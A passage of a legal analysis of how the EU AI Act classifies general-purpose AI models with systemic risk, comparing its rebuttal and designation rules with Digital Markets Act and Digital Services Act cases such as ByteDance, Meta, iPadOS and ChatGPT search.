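ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was less successful. It notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, and the Commission designated it about nine weeks later without a market investigation. ByteDance did not deny that it met the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the required number. But ByteDance argued, among other things, that its impact on the EU market was small, because its EU turnover was below €7.5 billion and its market value came mainly from China. The Commission answered that meeting either the turnover or the market value test was enough, and that a company's worldwide market value indicated what it could afford to do in Europe, such as buying innovative rivals.

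On 17 July 2024, the General Court of the European Union dismissed ByteDance's challenge in *Bytedance Ltd v European Commission*. It held that a company's arguments need not be expressed in figures but must relate directly to at least one of the presumptions. Economic arguments about market definition or the efficiency of the company's conduct do not count. The court treated the list of relevant evidence in the law's preamble as examples. If the list were complete, a company could hardly ever rebut the presumption of an entrenched position, because the only evidence listed for it is the number of years above the user thresholds.

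The parties also disagreed about how strong the arguments had to be. ByteDance thought that raising doubts should be enough to obtain a market investigation. The court pointed to the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" and required arguments capable of showing "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are called into question. It added that a company need not definitively disprove a presumption.

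ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, which scheduled a hearing for 12 May 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearing* notice. At the hearing, ByteDance argued that the General Court's standard would make success excessively difficult. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket everyone looks small* reports that ByteDance wanted relevant arguments backed by evidence to be enough, even if they were not conclusive.

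On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court, recommended dismissing the appeal. Schrepel (2026) reports in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi kept the "high degree of plausibility" standard and explained that arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" unfortunate and concluded that the Commission must open a market investigation before it can reject arguments that meet the standard. His opinion covers only part of the appeal and does not bind the Court, which had not ruled when Schrepel wrote on 19 October.

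Schrepel, a critic of the Digital Markets Act, searched 1,061 EU judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance judgment, so the standard is new and has little case law behind it. He also points out that in ordinary EU competition law, the authority has to prove its case and a company can bring new evidence to court.

### Messenger and Marketplace

The General Court of the European Union applied the same standard in *Meta Platforms, Inc. v European Commission* (2026) when it rejected Meta's arguments about its messaging service Messenger. Meta said that businesses and consumers had 67 million conversations a day by email in 2020, but at most 5 million on Messenger. It also said that 73% of people who used online messaging used more than one service. The court found this evidence insufficient because the 73% figure covered only Germany in 2021 and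 Meta had not shown how much time people spent on each service. Messenger also had far more than 10,000 business users, which counted against Meta.

Meta complained that the Commission had treated Gmail and Outlook more favourably than Messenger. The court replied that Meta had compared only user numbers and had not shown that the services operated in similar circumstances. One difference is that people can email someone who uses another provider, whereas Messenger users cannot freely write to users of other services. The court also refused to consider evidence Meta had not submitted to the Commission during the original procedure. If EU judges take the same approach to the AI Act, a developer that leaves a benchmark result out of its notification may not be able to rely on that result in court.

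Meta's challenge succeeded for Marketplace, its service for buying and selling goods. At the end of July 2023, weeks before the designation, Meta had limited how many listings each user could post. The Commission relied on data from the previous three years and did not properly analyse the change. The General Court annulled this part of the decision because the legality of an EU decision depends on the facts when the institution adopts it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026).

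This could matter a great deal for AI models, because the guidelines compare a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If a much stronger model appears before the Commission answers, the developer could cite the Marketplace ruling and insist on a comparison with the newer model. A slow answer would tend to help the developer's case, although the developer would have to meet the stricter duties in the meantime.

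### How the two tests differ

The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act borrow heavily from the Digital Markets Act. Their sentence on the burden of proof repeats that law's preamble almost word for word, and they also apply its test of whether a company's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. But "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52 of the AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, so a developer could argue in court that legislators deliberately left the word out and that a lower standard applies.

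In reply, the Commission could reasonably point to Article 52(3), under which it rejects arguments that are not sufficiently substantiated where the developer "was not able to demonstrate" that its model poses no systemic risk. Demonstrating something normally takes more than casting serious doubt on the opposite.

The AI Act also has no equivalent of a market investigation, so an AI developer's arguments have to settle the matter in one step. Under the Digital Markets Act, serious doubt is usually enough only to start such an investigation. ByteDance pointed out that in other cases the Commission had reserved immediate release for arguments that "clearly and comprehensively" showed that a service did not qualify. The AI Act's test is easier to pass than the Digital Markets Act's if the Commission releases a model whenever the presumption is in serious doubt, but considerably harder if it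 insists on proof. The guidelines suggest the easier test but do not guarantee that a developer who meets it will succeed.

Under the AI Act, a developer owes the stricter duties as soon as its model crosses the threshold, even while it contests the presumption. Under the Digital Markets Act, a designated gatekeeper has six months to comply, and Apple and Microsoft owed no gatekeeper duties for iMessage and Bing while the Commission investigated those services. The AI Act's approach protects the public better while officials deliberate, but it makes a rebuttal less valuable, since the developer may already have paid for the evaluations and security measures by the time it wins.

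Dividing up a product is unlikely to help under either law. In July 2026 the General Court agreed with the Commission that the versions of Apple's App Store for different devices form a single service, according to Xinhua's *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The AI Act guidelines likewise treat a developer's successive versions of a model as a single model.

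### A model just above the threshold

The company planning a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a reasonable case. Meta used about three times as much compute for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, and that model is now far behind the best. The planned model exceeds the threshold by only 20%, whereas TikTok and Messenger were far above theirs. The company could also use benchmarks to argue its case more directly than Meta could for Messenger, because "most advanced" is easier to test than "important gateway". If the model clearly trails the leaders on a broad set of tests, the Commission would struggle to explain why it has high-impact capabilities.

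The result is still hard to predict, because the guidelines don't settle which benchmarks to use or say how far a model must trail the best ones. A company with unusually efficient training methods might come close to the leaders with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, in which case its rebuttal should fail. The word "exceptionally" is another difficulty, because if the threshold is out of date, developers of most models just above it could make the same argument, and their cases would not be exceptional. The Commission might reasonably prefer to raise the threshold for everyone. A developer could respond with Biondi's criticism of the word "exceptionally", particularly if the Court of Justice agrees with him.

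Many developers in this position would probably find it easier to train a little less. Cutting the data from 20 trillion tokens to 16 trillion would reduce the total to 9.6 × 10^24. The presumption would then not apply, and the model would probably be only slightly weaker. But later updates count towards the total, leaving little room to improve the model after release. A rebuttal makes more sense for a developer that expects to keep training its model, or that can get an answer before the duties begin.

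The European Commission reports that, in the first year of the rules, the AI Office received information from developers and discussed compliance with them, but mentions no rebuttal. Outsiders might not hear of one, because Article 52 does not require the Commission to disclose which developers have contested the presumption or what it told them. Under the Digital Markets Act, by contrast, the Commission publicly named all seven services that avoided designation.

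## Naming a model or service that the threshold misses

A developer that keeps its model below 10^25 FLOP avoids the compute presumption, but the European Commission can still put the model in the stricter tier by naming it. Article 51(1)(b), as the Commission reproduces it, allows this when a model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those of a model that meets the capability test. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act in either case.

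Under the Act's wording, a model below the threshold that performs as well as the best models already meets the capability test, so its developer owes the stricter duties even if the European Commission has not designated the model. However, the Commission says in its questions and answers that it does not expect developers of models below 10^25 FLOP to notify it or carry out the safety and security duties unless it has designated the model. This statement does not bind the courts, but the Commission could hardly fine a developer for relying on it, so in practice the duties for models below the threshold begin with designation.

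### From warning to decision

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can issue a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions in Article 51 for the stricter tier, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. An alert must describe the facts, give reasons and identify a contact at the developer. It can also include information the panel has gathered itself, for example by testing a model that anyone can download. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert, according to the implementing rules reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

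After an alert, the Commission may demand information or evaluate the model, once it has informed the AI Board, which represents the member states. It is not obliged to designate the model. The preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 163* page, describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations.

Article 52(4) mentions designation after an alert about a concrete risk, but not after an alert that the panel suspects a model meets the Article 51 conditions, even though that would be the more obvious reason to designate. The omission looks like a drafting slip, because Recital 113, in Mishcon de Reya's copy, describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models that may belong in the tier. It probably makes little difference, since the Commission can act on its own initiative after any alert.

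Other people can also point the AI Office to a model. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These companies may be the first to notice that a little-known model performs unusually well.

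The Act sets no deadline for a designation under Article 52(4) and gives the developer no time to prepare. The provider of a service named under the Digital Services Act has four months, and a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act has six. An AI developer would apparently have to meet the stricter duties at once, unless the Commission wrote a transition period into its decision.

### The seven criteria

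The Commission must consider all seven criteria in Annex XIII, but the annex does not rank them or set a minimum for any (text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*).

Criteria (a) to (c) concern how the developer built the model: the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The parameter count is easy to establish but can mislead, as it does for DeepSeek-V3. Dataset size can be measured in tokens, but quality has no agreed unit. Compute is still useful for assessing a model below the compute threshold, because the Commission can treat 9 × 10^24 FLOP as stronger evidence than 10^23. The annex also accepts estimates of training cost, time and energy use, which helps when nobody outside the company knows how many operations the training took.

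Criterion (d) covers the types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each type. The Commission could therefore compare an image generator with the best image generators rather than with chatbots. A model that can design genetic sequences might deserve attention even if it writes poorly, though it would still have to be a general-purpose model.

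Criterion (e) covers benchmarks and other evaluations of what the model can do. The annex mentions how many tasks the model can perform without further training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it has access to. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. The Commission can also use this criterion to account for techniques that the compute threshold misses, including distillation and long reasoning at run time.

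Criteria (f) and (g) concern how widely people use the model. Under (f), the Commission considers whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU market. The annex creates a presumption of high impact once the developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. On a literal reading, a company that has an account but never uses the model could count towards the total. Under (g), the Commission considers the number of registered end users, but the annex gives no figure.

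The Digital Markets Act also uses a threshold of 10,000 business users, but a company must also have 45 million end users and meet a size test. Under the AI Act, a model with 10,000 business users is presumed to meet one of seven criteria. Reaching that number does not require the developer to notify anyone, and the model enters the stricter tier only if the Commission decides that it should.

### Turning benchmark results into a score

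*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written by outside experts and published by the Joint Research Centre, describes a possible method for measuring capabilities. The method combines several benchmark results into a single score and compares it with the score of a reference model.

The regulator would first collect the results of many models on the same tests. It would then apply principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of results that differs most between models. Hobbhahn and his co-authors interpret this combination as general capability. Their worked example uses more than 30 models and four tests: MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of the mathematics test MATH, and HumanEval (short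 programming tasks). The regulator would express each result as a fraction between 0 and 1 and multiply it by the test's weight: 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for the mathematics test and 1.98 for HumanEval. The score is the sum of the four products minus 5.25.

The regulator would set the threshold at the score of a model on the borderline of the most advanced group. As an illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that scores 0.99. A model with results of 75%, 55%, 70% and 90% on the four tests would score about 1.89, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

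To save money, the regulator could test models in stages. A model below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further testing. The next stage would require at least 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH. Only models that passed would take the more expensive tests, in which they work as agents on tasks such as repairing real software. These percentages are illustrative. One drawback of this order is that a model that is excellent at operating computers but mediocre at answering exam questions might never reach the tests on which it does best.

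A developer might also try to make its model look weak. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. If the regulator got substantially better results using the developer's stated method, the regulator's results would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect a low score to hurt the developer's reputation, which is plausible for a company that markets its model on performance.

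A more basic difficulty is that the scale cannot distinguish between models once they answer nearly everything correctly, because even perfect results on all four tests would score only 4.90. In 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues suspected that HumanEval no longer separated the leading models, and they recommended revising the tests and the threshold every six months. The method would still work after such revisions, but the formula above would not be a sensible basis for a decision in late 2026. Hobbhahn and colleagues also left open whether the Commission should use the method to classify models under Article 51 at all.

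### Counting users

A widely used model can cause harm without being especially capable. In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) focused on biases in how models present information. A slight political slant may barely affect one user, but it could influence public debate if millions of people consult the same model. They thought such harms were less severe than those a highly capable model might cause, but were almost certainly happening already.

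They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, excluding those who only read its output. For a chat service, they would count the registered users who send more than a set number of requests in a month. Where a service needs no registration, they would count internet addresses, though this would count some people more than once. Many companies connect to a model through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets their own software send it requests. One API customer may run an app with a million users, so the regulator would also need figures from the app's operator.

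Röttger and colleagues point out that downloads, online mentions and search statistics don't show how many people in the EU use a particular model in a particular month. Surveys would not help much either, because people who use ChatGPT often don't know which model they are using. The researchers therefore propose that companies offering models to users report their user numbers every month, whether or not they developed the models, and that the regulator add up the numbers for each model. They expect a reporting threshold in the thousands of users, which would cover hundreds of companies, but reach would count towards systemic risk only when a model had millions of users.

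This threshold is much higher than 10,000 business users, though the two figures count different things. The study also does not address whether the AI Act permits such a reporting system. The Commission can demand information from a model's developer, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models do not require companies that only host another developer's model to routinely report their users.

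It is also uncertain whether reach alone could justify a designation. Article 51(1)(b) refers to equivalent capabilities "or an impact", and the preamble treats a significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high capabilities. But the Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The developer of a popular model without such capabilities could argue that the model poses no systemic risk in the legal sense. Röttger and colleagues consider it feasible to use reach as one criterion among several, which is safer than treating it as sufficient.

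There is also a practical objection that some duties in the stricter tier, such as protecting the weights against theft, do little about political or cultural bias. Röttger and colleagues found that most of the duties in a draft of the EU's code of practice were general enough to cover bias, but that the draft emphasized dangerous capabilities far more. They also warned that designations based on reach could stretch the regulator's expertise and prove politically contentious.

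### A designation worked through

Suppose a start-up publishes the weights of a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 25 billion of which are active for each token. It trained the model on 30 trillion tokens, which works out to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP by the short formula. Reinforcement learning added 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, for a total of 6 × 10^24. Even if the true total is 30% higher, the model stays below the threshold.

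The model performs about as well as the best public models on up-to-date tests, and it can complete long programming tasks with little supervision. About 14,000 EU businesses have registered for the start-up's API and two million people for its chat app. Several cloud companies host the model, and anyone can download it.

| Annex XIII criterion | Facts in this case | Main source of evidence |
|---|---|---|
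| (a) Parameters | 400 billion, 25 billion active | Published weights |
| (b) Training data | 30 trillion tokens, heavily filtered | Public summary of training data; information request |
| (c) Training compute | 6 × 10^24 FLOP | Developer's records, or estimates from chips, time and energy |
| (d) Inputs and outputs | Text and images in, text out | Published model |
| (e) Capabilities | Close to the best; works autonomously with tools | Tests by the AI Office, the scientific panel or outside evaluators |
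| (f) Business users | 14,000 registered with the developer | Developer's customer records |
| (g) End users | Two million on the developer's app, unknown elsewhere | Developer's records; voluntary figures from cloud companies |

The AI Office could download an open model's weights and test the model without asking for access. It could also choose the software tools the model uses, so it would not depend on how hard the developer had tried to get good results. With a closed model, it would first need the developer's published results or access to the model.

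Other evidence would be harder to get because the model is open. The start-up does not know how many people use downloaded copies. It may also have few records of the training, since the Act exempts developers of open-source models outside the stricter tier from certain documentation duties. The Commission could send a formal information request, but the start-up could only provide figures it had kept.

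Suppose the model gets 84% on MMLU-Pro, 80% on GPQA-diamond and 95% on each of the other two tests in the Joint Research Centre study. Its score would be about 3.6, far above GPT-4o's 0.99, but this would show only that the model is much better than one from 2024. For a sound decision, the Commission would need harder tests and a recent reference model, and it would have to explain why it chose them.

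The case for designation would then rest mainly on criterion (e). The power to designate exists for models that are more capable than their compute suggests, so the start-up would have a weak reply if it argued that it used 40% less compute than the threshold. The 14,000 business users would strengthen the case because they trigger the presumption under criterion (f). The incomplete count of end users should not prevent a decision, because the annex lists that number as a factor for the Commission to consider and does not set a minimum.

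The case would be much weaker if the same model performed no better than GPT-4o. The model would still have 14,000 business users, so the presumption of high market impact would apply. But the Commission would have to argue that wide use of an ordinary model amounts to an impact "equivalent" to that of the most advanced models, and the Act's definition of systemic risk would favor the start-up.

Designation would also be less effective for an open model than for a closed one. The start-up would have to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents, but it could not recall copies people had already downloaded. The Commission has to learn about such a model early if it wants the duties to affect what gets released.

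### Asking for another look

A developer must wait at least six months after a designation decision before asking the Commission to reassess it. Under Article 52(5), in the European Commission's text, the request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission has to take the request into account, but it "may" decide whether to reassess the designation. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

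The start-up's most likely new reason is that other developers have released better models. A drop in business users could also help. An argument that the Commission misread the original test results would not qualify, because it does not rest on anything that has changed since the decision. The start-up would have to take that argument to court.

The Commission is more flexible with developers that notify a model above the threshold and contest the presumption. According to its questions and answers, it may consider information a developer submits after notifying, and its decision can set conditions for a later reassessment. This partly makes up for Article 52 having no procedure for adding measured results.

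Article 52(6) requires a public list of systemic-risk models, covering both those above the compute threshold and those named individually. The article sets no date for the first list and does not specify what each entry must contain. The Commission must protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Trade secrecy could justify leaving out an exact compute figure, but it is a weak reason to withhold the name of a model that the developer sells to the public.

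### The AI Act's naming power in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any designation under Article 52(4) or published the list. Without the list, business customers have no official way to check whether a model is in the stricter tier, and outsiders cannot spot a model that the Commission has missed.

In February, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* that an internal document de-prioritised more detailed designation criteria for the year, along with a method for estimating energy consumption. The Commission preferred to work on procedural rules for general-purpose models, supervised testing schemes for companies and the AI Office's role in market surveillance. It can still designate a model using the existing criteria in Annex XIII, but developers have less idea of how it would weigh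 them.

The AI Office has instead begun by questioning developers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests, without naming the companies, in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing the models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

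More than 30 AI companies received a separate set of questions on copyright. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked for themselves whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their stricter duties. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards.

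The reported questions mostly concern how known developers of advanced models handle risk, so they would help little in finding a strong model from a company the AI Office has not yet noticed. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice. These would also help little, because officials can hold them only with developers they already know about.

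The small number of staff is probably part of the explanation. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for these enforcement powers had 36 people in July 2026. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) called the office significantly under-resourced and noted that few independent evaluators are qualified to test the most advanced models. He cited a recommendation by Pour Demain, a non-profit group, for at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its figure is not neutral, but the 36 people must supervise the companies already in the tier before they can look for models outside it.

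In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups argued that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. This capacity would help with designations, because an office that can verify a declared compute total can also estimate one that a developer has not declared.

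### iPadOS and the cloud investigations

The Commission has used a similar power under the Digital Markets Act. After a market investigation, it can designate a company as a gatekeeper if the company falls short of the numerical thresholds but still meets the three underlying requirements.

Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, did not meet the end-user threshold. The Commission opened an investigation in September 2023 and designated Apple, already a gatekeeper for its iPhone operating system, for iPadOS on 29 April 2024. It found that iPadOS had about eleven times the required number of business users, and that the number of end users was close to the threshold and likely to rise. It also found that both groups were locked in, because consumers had reasons to stay with Apple's other products and app developers could not easily give up such a commercially attractive audience.

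This was a fairly easy case because one number was far above its threshold, another was only just below, and the Commission already knew the company well. The investigation still took almost eight months. That is reasonable for a tablet system that had been on sale for years, but a leading AI model could be out of date by the end of a similar investigation.

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened two further investigations, into Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, and aimed to complete them in about twelve months. Both services rent out computing power and storage, and neither met the thresholds. User numbers are a weaker measure of importance here than they were for iPadOS. A cloud service sells mainly to businesses, whose own users may not know that they depend on it, so a test based on tens of millions of monthly end users can miss its importance. The same problem arises for an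 AI model that reaches the public mostly through other companies' apps.

### Flexibility, unpredictability and political pressure

Without a power to name individual models, the AI Act would have no reliable way to cover highly capable models trained efficiently enough to stay below the compute threshold. Lowering the threshold would bring in many unremarkable models along with the few strong ones, whereas naming lets the Commission designate a single model based on evidence about it. Naming also weakens the incentive to stop training just below the threshold, at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, because a developer that does so may still face the stricter duties if its model is outstanding.

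Designation below the threshold makes it harder for developers to predict which rules will apply to them. A company can calculate its compute total before training, but it cannot predict the result of an overall assessment with seven unweighted criteria, some of which depend on how rivals perform and how many customers sign up later. The problem is worse for small companies, which may not have budgeted for the evaluations and security measures that the stricter tier requires. The Commission has said that it expects nothing from developers below the threshold before designation, so they need not fear fines for the past, but they would still face the sudden cost of complying.

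Political pressure could push the Commission either toward or away from designating a model. The Commission is a political body, and it promotes European AI companies as well as supervising them. A member government might lobby against the designation of its national champion, and naming a foreign model could complicate trade talks. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament may press for designation after an incident, whether or not the model involved meets the criteria. No public evidence shows that such pressure has influenced a decision under Article 52(4), but broad criteria would make any influence hard to detect.

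The scientific panel offers some protection, because a majority of its independent experts has to support an alert and give reasons for it. But the Commission can designate a model without an alert or decline to act on one, and Article 90 does not require anyone to publish the alert. The Commission would find it harder to ignore the panel quietly if it had to publish a summary of each alert and explain within a fixed time why it had or had not designated the model.

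Publishing guidance on the criteria would make designation more predictable with little loss of flexibility. The Commission could name the current reference model and tests, update them every six months as Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest, and state how far reach can compensate for weaker capabilities. A developer planning a model at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could then test an early version and estimate how likely the model is to be designated. The Commission could still depart from the guidance if it gave reasons.

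## How the Digital Services Act turns user numbers into a list

The Digital Services Act leaves the Commission much less to judge than the AI Act does, because it uses a single user count, which companies calculate themselves. It can be harder to decide what kind of service a product is. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold, and the Commission took another ten months to designate it.

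### Counting users

Article 24(2) requires online platforms and search engines to publish their average number of monthly users in the EU at least once every six months. The first figures were due on 17 February 2023. Each figure is an average over the previous six months, so a single exceptional month rarely determines whether a service reaches the threshold of 45 million. A service with 40 million users for five months and 60 million in the sixth averages 43.3 million and stays below the threshold. A service that grows by 6 million a month, from 30 million to 60 million, averages 45 million and reaches it.

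The Act counts "active recipients", a wider group than customers or account holders. Under its preamble (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), both a person who only looks at an offer on a shopping site and the trader who posted it count. The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023), a non-binding staff guide, also includes advertisers. The test for search engines is narrower, because a person must submit a query and see information that the search engine has indexed and presented. Someone who opens the page and leaves does not count, nor does the owner of a website that appears in the results.

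Where possible, a company should count a person only once if they use both its app and its website. It may leave out bots if it can identify them. But the guide warns that the Act does not permit companies to track people to avoid double counting, so a service that many people use without logging in will probably count some of them twice.

Companies must publish the figure but, unlike an AI developer whose model crosses the compute threshold, do not have to notify the Commission. Under Article 24(3), the Commission or the national regulator can demand an up-to-date figure and an explanation of how it was calculated. The preamble also allows them to ask a fast-growing service to report more often than every six months.

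### From the count to the duties

The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. Once a service reaches it, the Commission must designate the service after involving the company's home member state, but Article 33 sets no deadline for doing so.

The Commission made its first designations quickly. Amazon announced on 17 February 2023 that its store had more than 45 million users. Five days later the Commission sent Amazon its preliminary findings and informed Luxembourg, according to CURIA's *Amazon EU Sarl* (2025), a judgment in Amazon's later challenge to its designation. On 25 April the Commission named its first 17 platforms and two search engines, as the marketing news site PPC Land reports. By the end of August 2026 the total had reached 28.

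The Commission must notify the company of the decision, which is the binding act, and inform everyone else by publishing an up-to-date list in the EU's Official Journal. The extra duties begin four months after the notification, which for the first group meant 25 August 2023.

A service must be listed before the stricter rules apply to it, because Article 33(1) limits them to services that have at least 45 million users "and which are designated". The Commission has no deadline for designating these services, so it keeps considerable control over when the duties start.

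### When a service gives no figure

Some companies were reluctant to publish a number. In February 2023, YouTube reported 401.7 million users and Airbnb 30.6 million, but Spotify gave only "less than 45 million", according to Agence Europe's *European Commission reminds online platforms and search engines of obligation to publish*. A Commission spokesperson insisted that "a number is a number" and complained about companies that had published only estimates.

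The online marketplace eBay said only that it did not consider itself a very large platform. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons thought that eBay had read Article 24(2) as not requiring an actual number. This reading had some basis, because the article refers to "information on" the average number of users. The Commission's guide included the question of whether companies must publish the actual number, but the answer more or less repeated the article.

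The Commission can designate a service even if the company has published no user numbers or has ignored a request for information. Article 33(4), which appears in full in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, lets the Commission use "any other information available", presumably including an outside measurement of the service's audience. When it relies on such information, or on additional details it has demanded from the company, it must give the company ten working days to comment on its preliminary findings. If the company does not reply, the Commission can still go ahead. A company that thinks the Commission's estimate is too high therefore has good reason to produce its own count.

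The Commission can still designate a platform that reports a user number below the threshold. Pornhub reported 33 million users in February 2023, and the Commission designated it that December. Its audience may have grown by more than a third in those ten months, or the Commission may have relied on other data.

These powers probably work better for ordinary websites than for chatbots. Market researchers can estimate how many people visit a shopping site, but only OpenAI can see how many ChatGPT users received an answer that drew on a web search. For chatbots like this, the Commission depends heavily on the company's own records.

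### The ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox designations

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's search feature in October 2024. Its published counts cover people who used that feature, not everyone who used ChatGPT.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2024 | 11.2 million | 25% |
| 31 March 2025 | 41.3 million | 92% |
| 30 September 2025 | 120.4 million | 268% |
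| 31 March 2026 | 159.1 million | 354% |
| 30 September 2026 | 185.6 million | 412% |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page.

When OpenAI published the 120.4 million figure in October 2025, GDN Online reported Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that officials were assessing it and would have to consider large language models "case-by-case". *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that they were still working on the classification when OpenAI published its next count on 27 April 2026. The designation came on 31 August.

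ChatGPT search had probably crossed the threshold of 45 million users well before OpenAI first reported it. The average for October 2024 to March 2025 was 3.7 million short. Moving the six-month window forward by one month replaces October with April, so the average would have passed 45 million if April had about 22 million more users than October. Given the rate of growth, the average very likely passed the threshold in the spring of 2025, some sixteen months before the designation. A request for monthly figures could have shown this at the time.

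Counting users explains only part of the delay. Amazon waited just five days for preliminary findings because nobody at the Commission doubted that an online shop open to other traders was a platform. ChatGPT's first reported user number above the threshold was nearly three times the threshold, but it was unclear whether the service belonged in any category the Commission could designate.

Reddit and Roblox were easier to classify. Both are online platforms because they spread their users' content to the public. Reddit hosts discussions, and Roblox lets people publish games for others to play.

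Sources disagree on the compliance deadline and on Roblox's user numbers. Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026) gives the deadline as the end of November. The European Commission gives January 2027, which fits the Act's four-month period, since four months from 31 August end on 31 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, puts Roblox at roughly 48 million users. The Commission's supervision page lists 46.6 million for Roblox and 57.2 million for Reddit, according to Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. The Commission notes there that the companies supplied the figures and that it has not necessarily accepted their methods.

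Roblox exceeds the threshold by so little that double counting could explain the margin. If about 3.5% of the users it counted were duplicates, the true figure would be just below 45 million. The Commission can still reasonably accept a declared figure above the threshold, because a company gains nothing by overstating its audience and taking on extra duties. The Commission has more reason to doubt a figure slightly below 45 million.

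### The case for calling a chatbot a search engine

Article 3(j) of the Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject. It may return the results "in any format". Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT fits this definition when it has access to the web. It turns a question into a search, gathers information from live websites and presents a summary with links. People can also make it their browser's default search engine.

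Website owners can keep their pages out of ChatGPT's results, but they can do the same with Google, which indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. The words "in principle" allow for such gaps, so they don't defeat the argument.

The best legal support for treating a chatbot as an online search engine comes from Recital 119 in the preamble to the AI Act. It says that a chatbot that searches websites, adds the results to its existing knowledge and produces a single answer from several sources may provide an online search engine. A recital in one law cannot settle the meaning of another, but this one shows that legislators had considered this kind of product by 2024 and did not think that a written answer disqualified it as a search engine.

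OpenAI's own conduct also makes the classification hard to dispute. According to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026), OpenAI has treated ChatGPT as subject to the general rules for search engines in its transparency reports since 2024. It also publishes user counts under Article 24(2), which it would not have to do if the search feature were neither a platform nor a search engine.

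*Searching for Answers* (2026), a Verfassungsblog article by Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, adds an economic argument. Publishers expect traffic from search engines to fall by 43% over three years as people read AI summaries instead of visiting websites. The article treats this threat to the media as evidence for a broad reading of "search engine", on the view that designation depends on identifying systemic risks. Under Article 33, however, designation depends only on the type of service and its number of users, and the company assesses the risks afterwards. The forecast is a good reason to want chatbots regulated, but it is weak evidence that the existing definition covers them.

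### The case against

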